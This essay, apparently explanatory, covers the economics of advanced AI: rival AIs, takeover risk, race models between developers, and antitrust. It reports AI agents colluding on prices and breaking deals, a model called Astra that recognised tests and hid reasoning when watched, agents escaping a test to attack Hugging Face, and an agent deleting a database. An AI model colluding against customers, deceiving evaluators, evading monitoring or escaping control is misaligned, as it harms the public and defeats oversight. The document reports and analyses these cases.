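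The experiment is the best evidence that economic interests can cause people to favour peace, because the shares were assigned at random. The studies of states are harder to interpret, since countries may trade more when they expect to remain at peace. None of this evidence involves a party that might soon be able to replace everything its trading partner sells.

In the interview, Salib gave the example of Guatemala, whose resources the United States could seize with little military difficulty. He thinks the United States buys Guatemalan coffee instead because conquest would be costly and trade is expected to continue. But Armstrong's other reasons for peace between unequal countries also apply to Guatemala, and they might not restrain an AI.

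The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little but avoided all-out war, probably because each feared nuclear retaliation. In 1914, Germany went to war with Britain, France and Russia despite trading heavily with all three. German leaders worried that within a few years Russia would be too strong to defeat, and Salib and Goldstein themselves list the First World War among the conflicts that fear of a rising power may have caused.

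## Would competition among AI systems protect people?

Rival AIs might restrain one another, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did. An AI that attacked people would have to consider how other AIs would respond, since they might want the same resources or fear being attacked themselves. Brin relies on this kind of rivalry to protect people, while Hanson relies on the laws that AIs would need among themselves.

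### Would the AIs' laws cover people?

In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also compares robots to immigrants. He argues that a country gains from capable newcomers who obey the law, and that their values matter much less. He makes exceptions for newcomers who can vote, because they might overturn the law, and for very unhappy ones, because they might revolt.

This explains why people should want law-abiding AIs, but not why AIs would obey the law. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, gives a reason to doubt that they would. Rules help people because people forget things, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. An AI without these weaknesses has less reason to value the rule of law. Such AIs might negotiate each dispute separately, leaving people with only what they could bargain for.

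*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that even a law-abiding AI would be second best, because an AI that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that only traded with them. A reader commenting on Hanson's post argues that markets became fair only once powerful people could no longer cheat, so the law has to include some way to prevent any one AI from taking control.

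Rivalry therefore protects people only if several AIs are similar in strength, they don't join forces against people, and they have some reason to include people in their laws.

Suppose there are three equally strong AIs, and people own property worth 90. Any two can overpower the third, and a pair that seizes the property gets 45 each. People can pay for protection, but they have to pay all three, because an unpaid AI could tempt another into an attack by offering it a larger share.

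| Cost of attacking, for each attacker | Each attacker's gain | Payment needed for all three AIs | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 135 | They cannot afford protection |
| 20 | 25 | 75 | 15 |
| 35 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

When an AI has nothing to lose by attacking, three rival AIs protect people no better than a single ruling AI. An attacker's possible losses include damage from fighting and becoming the next victim after helping to rob people. The fear of being the next victim is the best reason for AIs to include people in their laws, and Assadi's argument relies on it.

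### An AI that can't trust its helpers

Thompson sets aside Joshua Gans's argument that even a single AI has a reason to hold back. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) models a "jungle" economy in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power or resources. It has to spend resources to become stronger, so it robs the weakest people first and uses what it takes to become able to rob stronger ones. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI ends up with everything.

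Gans then assumes that the paperclip AI can gain power at the fastest rate only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would have its own goal, want more resources than the paperclip AI owns and become the stronger of the two, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It faces the same control problem with the specialist that people face with AI.

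In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a later article for a general audience, Gans (2018) acknowledges that this protection disappears if an AI can improve itself directly or is certain that it can control its helpers. A helper that was an exact copy of its maker, with the same goal, might pose no threat to it. The argument also does not apply if a person deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

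In the model, an AI that switches on the specialist is sure to lose everything, but a small chance of keeping control could change its decision. Suppose the AI owns 1 per cent of the world's resources, and a specialist would win all the rest but has only a 5 per cent chance of staying loyal. Switching it on is worth 5 per cent of the world's resources on average, five times what the AI already has. Only an AI that disliked risk, or already owned more than 5 per cent, would refuse.

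An AI has less reason to refuse to switch on such a specialist if it expects a competitor to do so, because it may lose its resources either way. Gans's argument therefore works best for an AI with no serious rivals, while Hanson's and Brin's arguments depend on there being several rivals. Gans also rules out alliances, so his model can't show whether AIs would join forces against people.

### Pricing agents

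Economists have had AIs set prices to test whether they cooperate at other people's expense. Two sellers can both profit by keeping prices high, although each could win customers by charging less. They can do this without talking to each other if each expects the other to answer a price cut with one of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs using Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error, could arrive at prices above the competitive level by themselves. The programs punished a price cut with low prices before gradually raising them. But they needed a long and costly training period, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

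Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested them in the market Calvano's team had used, where two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. The paper's formulas give the following prices and profits.

| | Price | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | 1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both charge what a single owner of the two firms would | 1.92 | 33.7 each |
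| One firm undercuts that price | 1.66 | 41.2 for the firm that undercuts |

If undercutting once would end cooperation for good, a seller keeps its price high when its discount factor is at least

(41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.40

The same calculation determined whether Thompson's AI would tax people or rob them. Patience leads an AI that rules people to leave them something to live on, but it makes an AI that sells to people more likely to overcharge them.

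Fish and colleagues gave each firm a separate agent based on GPT-4 and told it to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate, and nothing in their instructions suggested collusion. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned that lower prices bring in more sales, and total profits came close to what a single owner could earn.

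To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that the prospect of retaliation helped keep prices up. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

Collusion is less reliable among agents that differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient by telling it to maximise profit over a longer period.

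| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with more data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

This gives some support to Brin, who wants many separate AIs. But three agents charged higher prices than two did, and a difference in ability barely affected prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. For competition to protect people, rival AIs would therefore need to differ in more than ability.

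How firms set up their agents also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), buyers always choose the cheaper of two identical products, so even two competitors should push the price down close to cost. Agents that set a price every period and could see the full history of their rival's prices still kept prices high when they faced each other. Agents that received only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plans less often moved towards the competitive price.

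Bichler and colleagues also found that firms may have good reason to adopt such agents. Over 2,000 periods, language-model agents of the second kind earned 71 to 72 per cent of the industry's profit against four older learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them, which also benefited customers.

### Agents that make deals

Agents that can send messages don't have to guess what their rivals intend. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers agreed to fix prices from the outset, although their instructions contained nothing about cooperating.

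The AI testing company Andon Labs has models run competing vending machines in a simulated market. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals and later written "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one of three competing models to propose price-fixing, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

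These agreements don't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Reece (2026).

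If the three machines shared 300 sales equally at $2.15, each would make $65. If Sol cut its price by one cent and won every customer, it would make $192, which is why undercutting the others is tempting. Customers would save a cent a bottle but still pay 64 cents more than the drink cost the seller, so an AI that betrays its partners may do little for the people they had agreed to exploit.

Agents have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. The median price was $12, and for the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Yet people with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. People who rely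 on AIs to watch other AIs may likewise not notice when their own is outmatched.

The experiments are strong evidence that AI agents can collude without being told to, and that the number of sellers and the information they receive affect whether they do. But none of these agents could seize a customer's property or defeat a court. A price agreement also has to last, and if one seller breaks it, the others can punish that seller the next day. Seizing people's property, by contrast, might take only one joint attack, after which the AIs could go back to being rivals. So we can't infer from these experiments whether superintelligences would conspire against people.

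There is also a tension in hoping that rival AIs will be able to enforce laws but unable to collude, because both require an AI to pass up an immediate gain that others would punish it for taking. AIs that could maintain a law against theft could probably also maintain an agreement to exclude people from the law's protection.

### Losing out without an attack

People could lose out even if rival AIs obeyed the law and never colluded. In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies handing more and more of their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for their boards to follow. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No AI plans this, and if one company slowed down, others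 would take its place.

How quickly such companies could come to dominate depends on how fast they grow. Suppose, for illustration, that they make up 1 per cent of the economy and grow by 10 per cent a year, while companies that rely on people grow by 3 per cent. After 70 years the two groups are the same size, and after 140 the automated companies make up 99 per cent of the economy. If the automated companies grow by 30 per cent a year instead, they catch up in about 20 years.

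The growth of the automated companies harms the companies that rely on people when both groups need the same resources. Being outgrown is not harmful in itself, since the companies that rely on people become eight times larger in the 70 years that the automated companies, growing at 10 per cent, take to catch up.

Suppose a field can grow food that people would pay $1,000 a year for, or hold solar panels that would earn an AI company $3,000 a year after all costs except rent. The field goes to the higher bidder. A single AI company could rent it for slightly more than $1,000, but several competing companies would bid the rent up towards $3,000. Competition among AIs would therefore make the landowner richer but food harder to afford for people without land.

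In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extend the argument to governments and culture. They argue that institutions serve people partly because the institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do so. People's loss of influence in one area can spread to another, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the government.

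In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme scenario that he considers possible but not likely. Governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and these companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. They could then pressure a country by cutting off its access to AI. Once production and military strength no longer depend on population size, political and business leaders have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income.

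Carvalho also questions economists' usual assumption, in the comparative advantage argument, that human ability is fixed. People may stop learning skills that AI has made less valuable, and may have fewer skilled people to learn from. In the designs-and-repairs example, if people could do only 2 repairs an hour instead of 5 and their design work stayed the same, they would still have the comparative advantage in repairs. But their earnings at the best possible price would fall from 10 designs an hour to 4.

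More competition between AI companies would help with only part of this. Carvalho recommends competition policy as an important remedy, but writes that only the concentration of economic power depends on how well the leading companies can keep out rivals. Even in a market with hundreds of AI companies, leaders could stop needing workers and people could lose their skills.

### Owners, voters and regulators

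One reply to Critch's story, in which companies seem to run themselves, is that companies have owners. If people own the automated companies, they receive dividends as the companies grow and can use the money to outbid data centre operators for farmland. Owners can also replace managers or tell an AI to leave farmland alone. This reply is good as long as ownership is widespread and owners can still understand and control what their companies do.

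Even then, an owner who gives up profit to protect people may lose business to one who doesn't. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) models funders who are willing to make less money to develop safe AGI. He concludes that they could not minimise the harm from unrestricted AGI released by profit-seeking companies. Companies racing to develop AI face similar pressures.

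Governments can avoid this problem by applying the same rule to every company at once. Voters have made them do so before. According to Carvalho, industrialisation caused so much upheaval that every advanced economy built a welfare state to prevent revolution. This is evidence that people can change how markets affect them. But those governments needed their people's work and had reason to fear their anger, and Carvalho worries that AI could weaken both motives.

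Regulators already have some ways to make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting the data that rivals share and encouraging companies to use different algorithms. Bichler and colleagues recommend checking the information an agent receives, its instructions and its underlying model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that agents pass a test before they make market decisions. In its experiments, even a small model that started near the competitive price learned to collude. A US Justice Department official, quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

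These measures could lower prices and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but they wouldn't stop competing companies from outbidding people for land. Preventing that would take measures like those Smith favours, such as limits on data centres or taxes that fund people's incomes. A government will find it harder to impose them once it depends on AI companies for its revenue and defence, so voters have more power to steer the economy before then.

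## Does competition among AI developers make AI safer or more dangerous?

In most industries, competition makes products safer. A carmaker whose brakes fail loses customers to its rivals and has to compensate the people it injured. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that customers will punish unsafe AI products in the same way (Loupia 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). This pressure works well against failures that customers notice and that harm them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* mentions an AI agent that deleted a company's entire database, and few companies would keep paying for an agent like that.

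Developers also compete for staff. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says many recruits choose the company because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. The blogger thezvi, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner, and that even the best current practice is far from good enough.

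Customers can't reward a developer for safety if they can't tell how safe its models are. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) describes the safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, the model could tell that it was in a test. When told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Customers would have had even less evidence than the testers for judging its safety.

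The harm can also fall on people who bought nothing from the developer. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test, and hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Liability law can make a developer pay for such damage, but only up to what the developer owns. Suppose a $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which prevents $10 billion of harm on average. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so the precaution saves it only $0.5 billion on average, and its shareholders do better without it. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough without regulation.

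### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

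In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. They call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. But a disaster is now one percentage point more likely in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

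At that point the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so it gets 0.25 on average. If both had kept to full safety, each would still have won half the time and would have got 0.5. With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table uses the model's formulas to show how the chance of disaster depends on the teams and on what they know.

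| | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *µ* of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by taking risks. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

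Less hostile teams take fewer risks. So do teams for whom capability matters more than cutting corners, which is what a higher *µ* means.

More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the second team would find it worthwhile to take risks and overtake it.

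The percentages depend on an invented scale, so they don't measure how dangerous real AI development is. The model also has each team choose its safety level once, with no chance to react to the others.

### One prize or several

In an ordinary market, a company that comes second can still sell its product. In the race model, this corresponds to lower enmity, *e*. If a team gets half the prize when its rival succeeds, *e* is 0.5, and the risk in the first column falls from 50 per cent to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a remedy in which developers share the winnings.

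Several AI companies now sell competing models, so a developer can earn money without being first. Development would become more like a winner-take-all race if one developer could use AI to improve its own AI so fast that the others never caught up.

A developer also has more reason to be careful when its failure would leave the market to a competitor than when it would ruin them both. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of AI development, the risk falls only on the developers who ignore safety. Suppose that in the two-team example a failure ruined only the winner, and the other team could then build its own AI safely and take the prize. Each team would choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance that the winner failed would be 25 per cent instead of 50.

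The risk of harm to all developers can also give them a reason to slow down together, if they can watch and respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, but voluntarily keep to the pace of safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

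The risk of disaster has to be very high, though, before these firms gain from keeping pace with safety research. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and pacing would cut that growth to 10 per cent. With a constant risk from racing, the formulas imply that pacing makes both firms better off only if that risk is about 10 per cent a year or more. At 5 per cent a year, two firms that cared only about profit would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on everyone else, and the firms' calculation leaves that harm out.

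Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its most advanced AI for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, ignorance makes teams safer only because they can't respond to what they learn. Real developers can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to whether they should reveal their progress.

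But more openness is not always better. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If the firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If they learn faster but only partly trust each other, each may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that when the winner gains a large advantage, developers race however great the catastrophe would be. If a rival is going to release a dangerous AI anyway, a developer faces the disaster whether or not it holds back, so the size of the disaster gives it no reason to hold back. The two sets of models therefore disagree mainly about whether a developer that slows down can expect others to follow.

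### Races between states

Governments may also want to build superintelligence first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that a state, usually the United States, should treat building it before its rivals as more important than almost anything else. On that view, the state should avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow developers in other countries.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for states to race to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who favour racing assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

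If so, a rival that thought it was losing would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A superintelligence that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is when losing control is most likely. Even if the state kept control, whoever commanded the AI could override a democracy's checks and balances.

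They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a successful superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that builds it and nothing to its rival, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

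| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 0 |
| Race, with a 50% risk of disaster | 50 | 25 |
| Race, with a 20% risk of disaster | 80 | 40 |

A state that trusts its rival holds back if the risk is 50 per cent, but at 20 per cent it races whether or not it trusts its rival. The threshold is 40 per cent, so Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on how dangerous governments believe the race to be. Officials who think their own engineers can control a superintelligence may still see a prisoner's dilemma.

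Even in a trust dilemma, each side needs to know what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This now looks doubtful, because the companies with the most advanced models also sell AI to the public.

### What developers did in 2026

AI developers have described their position in similar terms. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international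 effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not call for a slowdown at that point.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Three days later, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

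In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This is an example of the competitive pressure that takes Armstrong's two teams from 0.8 to 0.5.

Still, developers sometimes slow down on their own. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic did this while Google was releasing four new models in quick succession, so competition does not force developers to move as fast as they can.

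A delay by one company may do little to slow AI as a whole when its rivals are close behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is two weeks ahead and waits six, its nearest rival takes the lead after two, and the most advanced AI arrives only two weeks later than it would have.

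Amodei therefore wants laws that bind every leading developer. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his November proposals were:

- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build a better one
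- safety standards that a company must meet before it can go further

The evaluators would address the secrecy problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and because the wait would be compulsory, no company would lose its place by waiting. Anthropic is testing its own 14-day wait. Thezvi supports many of the proposals but doubts that the risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, thinks the proposals are too weak.

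In September, Amodei had also proposed that democratic governments coordinate with undemocratic ones. According to Holland & Knight, he acknowledged that this would be the hardest step because it would require international inspections and ways to verify compliance.

### Protecting the public or the incumbents

Critics of Amodei's September essay questioned whether tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established AI companies more influence over industry standards, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out.

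Rules can have this effect. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small firms but not a newcomer trying to catch up. Established developers could also gain by helping to set the standards. In *The "Safety" Cartel*, aicentral points out that a company that helps set the safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model passes it.

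But a rule can protect both incumbents and the public. In the race model, excluding three of five teams cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent. Excluding them would also leave customers with fewer sellers and give the remaining sellers more power. The fact that incumbents gain from a rule is a good reason to have someone else set its thresholds, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

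### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without weighing their benefits, including those that fix prices or simply restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction of output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts would then be unlikely to accept any safety argument for it. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

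Companies may also share technical information about threats. In 2014, the US competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to cause legal problems, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that AI developers could share information about model vulnerabilities in the same way. An agreement between developers on when to release a model would carry much more legal risk.

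CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in September. The subscribers claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

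Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Kanter's argument holds for faults that customers would notice and punish, but not in the race model, where a team that is careful while its rivals are reckless is more likely to lose.

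The authorities have good reason to be suspicious. Loupia recalls that the European Union fined carmakers for agreeing not to clean up exhaust fumes more than the law required. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts about AI. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that limited competition. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance on what companies may do.

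A law that sets the same waiting period for everyone would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with one another. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, includes a version in which the law requires developers to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If an American developer could do nothing else during a 90-day wait, two waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei therefore also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, to make the lead last longer. China Daily, a state newspaper, objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Chip controls may also make it harder to build the trust that Katzke and Futerman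 think both countries need.

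## Do labour, capital and consumer still describe an economy with advanced AI?

Economists who model advanced AI disagree about how to classify it. Restrepo treats it as compute that people own, Barnett counts AI workers together with human workers as labour, and Thompson models a superintelligence as a ruler that taxes people. The choice affects the results because each of the usual categories carries assumptions.

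In a standard model, workers make decisions and can learn new jobs. Nobody can own a worker, and raising another takes about twenty years. Machines have owners, and factories can quickly make more, but a machine does nothing until a person puts it to use. Consumers are people, and production is valuable because it gives them what they want.

| | Worker | Machine | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone own it? | No | Yes | Yes, under current law |
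| How quickly can its numbers grow? | Slowly | As fast as factories can make it | As fast as factories can make chips |
| Can it learn a new job and look for work? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it want things for itself? | Yes | No | Possibly |

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk published on LessWrong, Kulveit traces the pairing of labour with capital to the Industrial Revolution, when land stopped being the main limit on production. The pairing has not fitted every economy. In a slave economy, Kulveit points out, it is unclear whether slaves count as labour or capital.

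### Byrnes's four complaints

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in August 2025 that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. By AGI he means a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company and running it for years. He complains that economists treat AGI as capital, expect the market for it to reach equilibrium, judge its importance by GDP, and think about trade more than force. The last complaint resembles Yudkowsky's objection to the argument from Ricardo.

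Byrnes thinks that calling AGI capital makes people picture something like an injection-moulding machine, and nobody asks what such a machine wants or whether it will betray them. The label also affects forecasts of how quickly AGI will spread through the economy. New machinery typically takes decades to spread, but an educated immigrant can find work within weeks, and an AGI that looked for its own opportunities might be more like the immigrant.

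Byrnes also criticises economists who leave AGI out without saying so. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Byrnes accepts that Acemoglu may assume AI will not go far beyond today's language models, but he thinks a paper that depends on this assumption should state it at the start.

His complaint about markets combines two familiar principles, which he sets out in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025). When the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls. AGI is both labour and a manufactured product. The first principle implies that it will stay expensive, so people could still be well paid, while the second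 implies that it will become cheap. Tabarrok relies mainly on the first principle, and Newman on the second.

Suppose an hour of AI work earns $10 and costs $4. Owners build more AI until an hour earns only $4, but by then mass production has cut the cost to $2, so they keep building. The new AI workers also start companies that need more workers, which pushes the earnings from an hour back up to $6. Byrnes concludes that this market has no equilibrium, and that the economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year until solar panels and factories covered the Earth.

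Economists can partly answer this, because supply can equal demand every day while prices and quantities keep changing, and growth models have long described economies that never stop expanding. But Byrnes is right that neither principle alone is enough to predict the price of AI work, which depends on whether new uses appear faster than new chips. He guesses that an hour of superhuman AI would cost well under $0.10. At that price, someone who could do only what AI does would earn less than a dollar for ten hours' work.

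### Counting AI as labour

Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, works out what happens if AGI simply counts as more labour. Cunningham is an economist who used to work at OpenAI. He uses a standard production function, like Barnett's but without land:

*Y* = *AK*ᵃ*L*ᵇ

Here *a*, the exponent on capital, is one third and *b*, the exponent on labour, is two thirds. Doubling labour multiplies output by 2ᵇ, a rise of about 59 per cent. Cunningham's draft puts the rise at a third, which understates his own case.

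He imagines 100 million AGIs in the United States, each able to do one person's work, with the number doubling every year. The country's labour force is about 167 million people, so the total labour of people and AGIs grows by 37 per cent in the first year and 91 per cent in the fifth. The table shows what his formula gives for these numbers, with capital and technology held fixed.

| AGI workers | Output (before AGI = 100) | Human wage (before AGI = 100) | Share of income paid to people for work |
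|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| 100 million | 137 | 86 | 42% |
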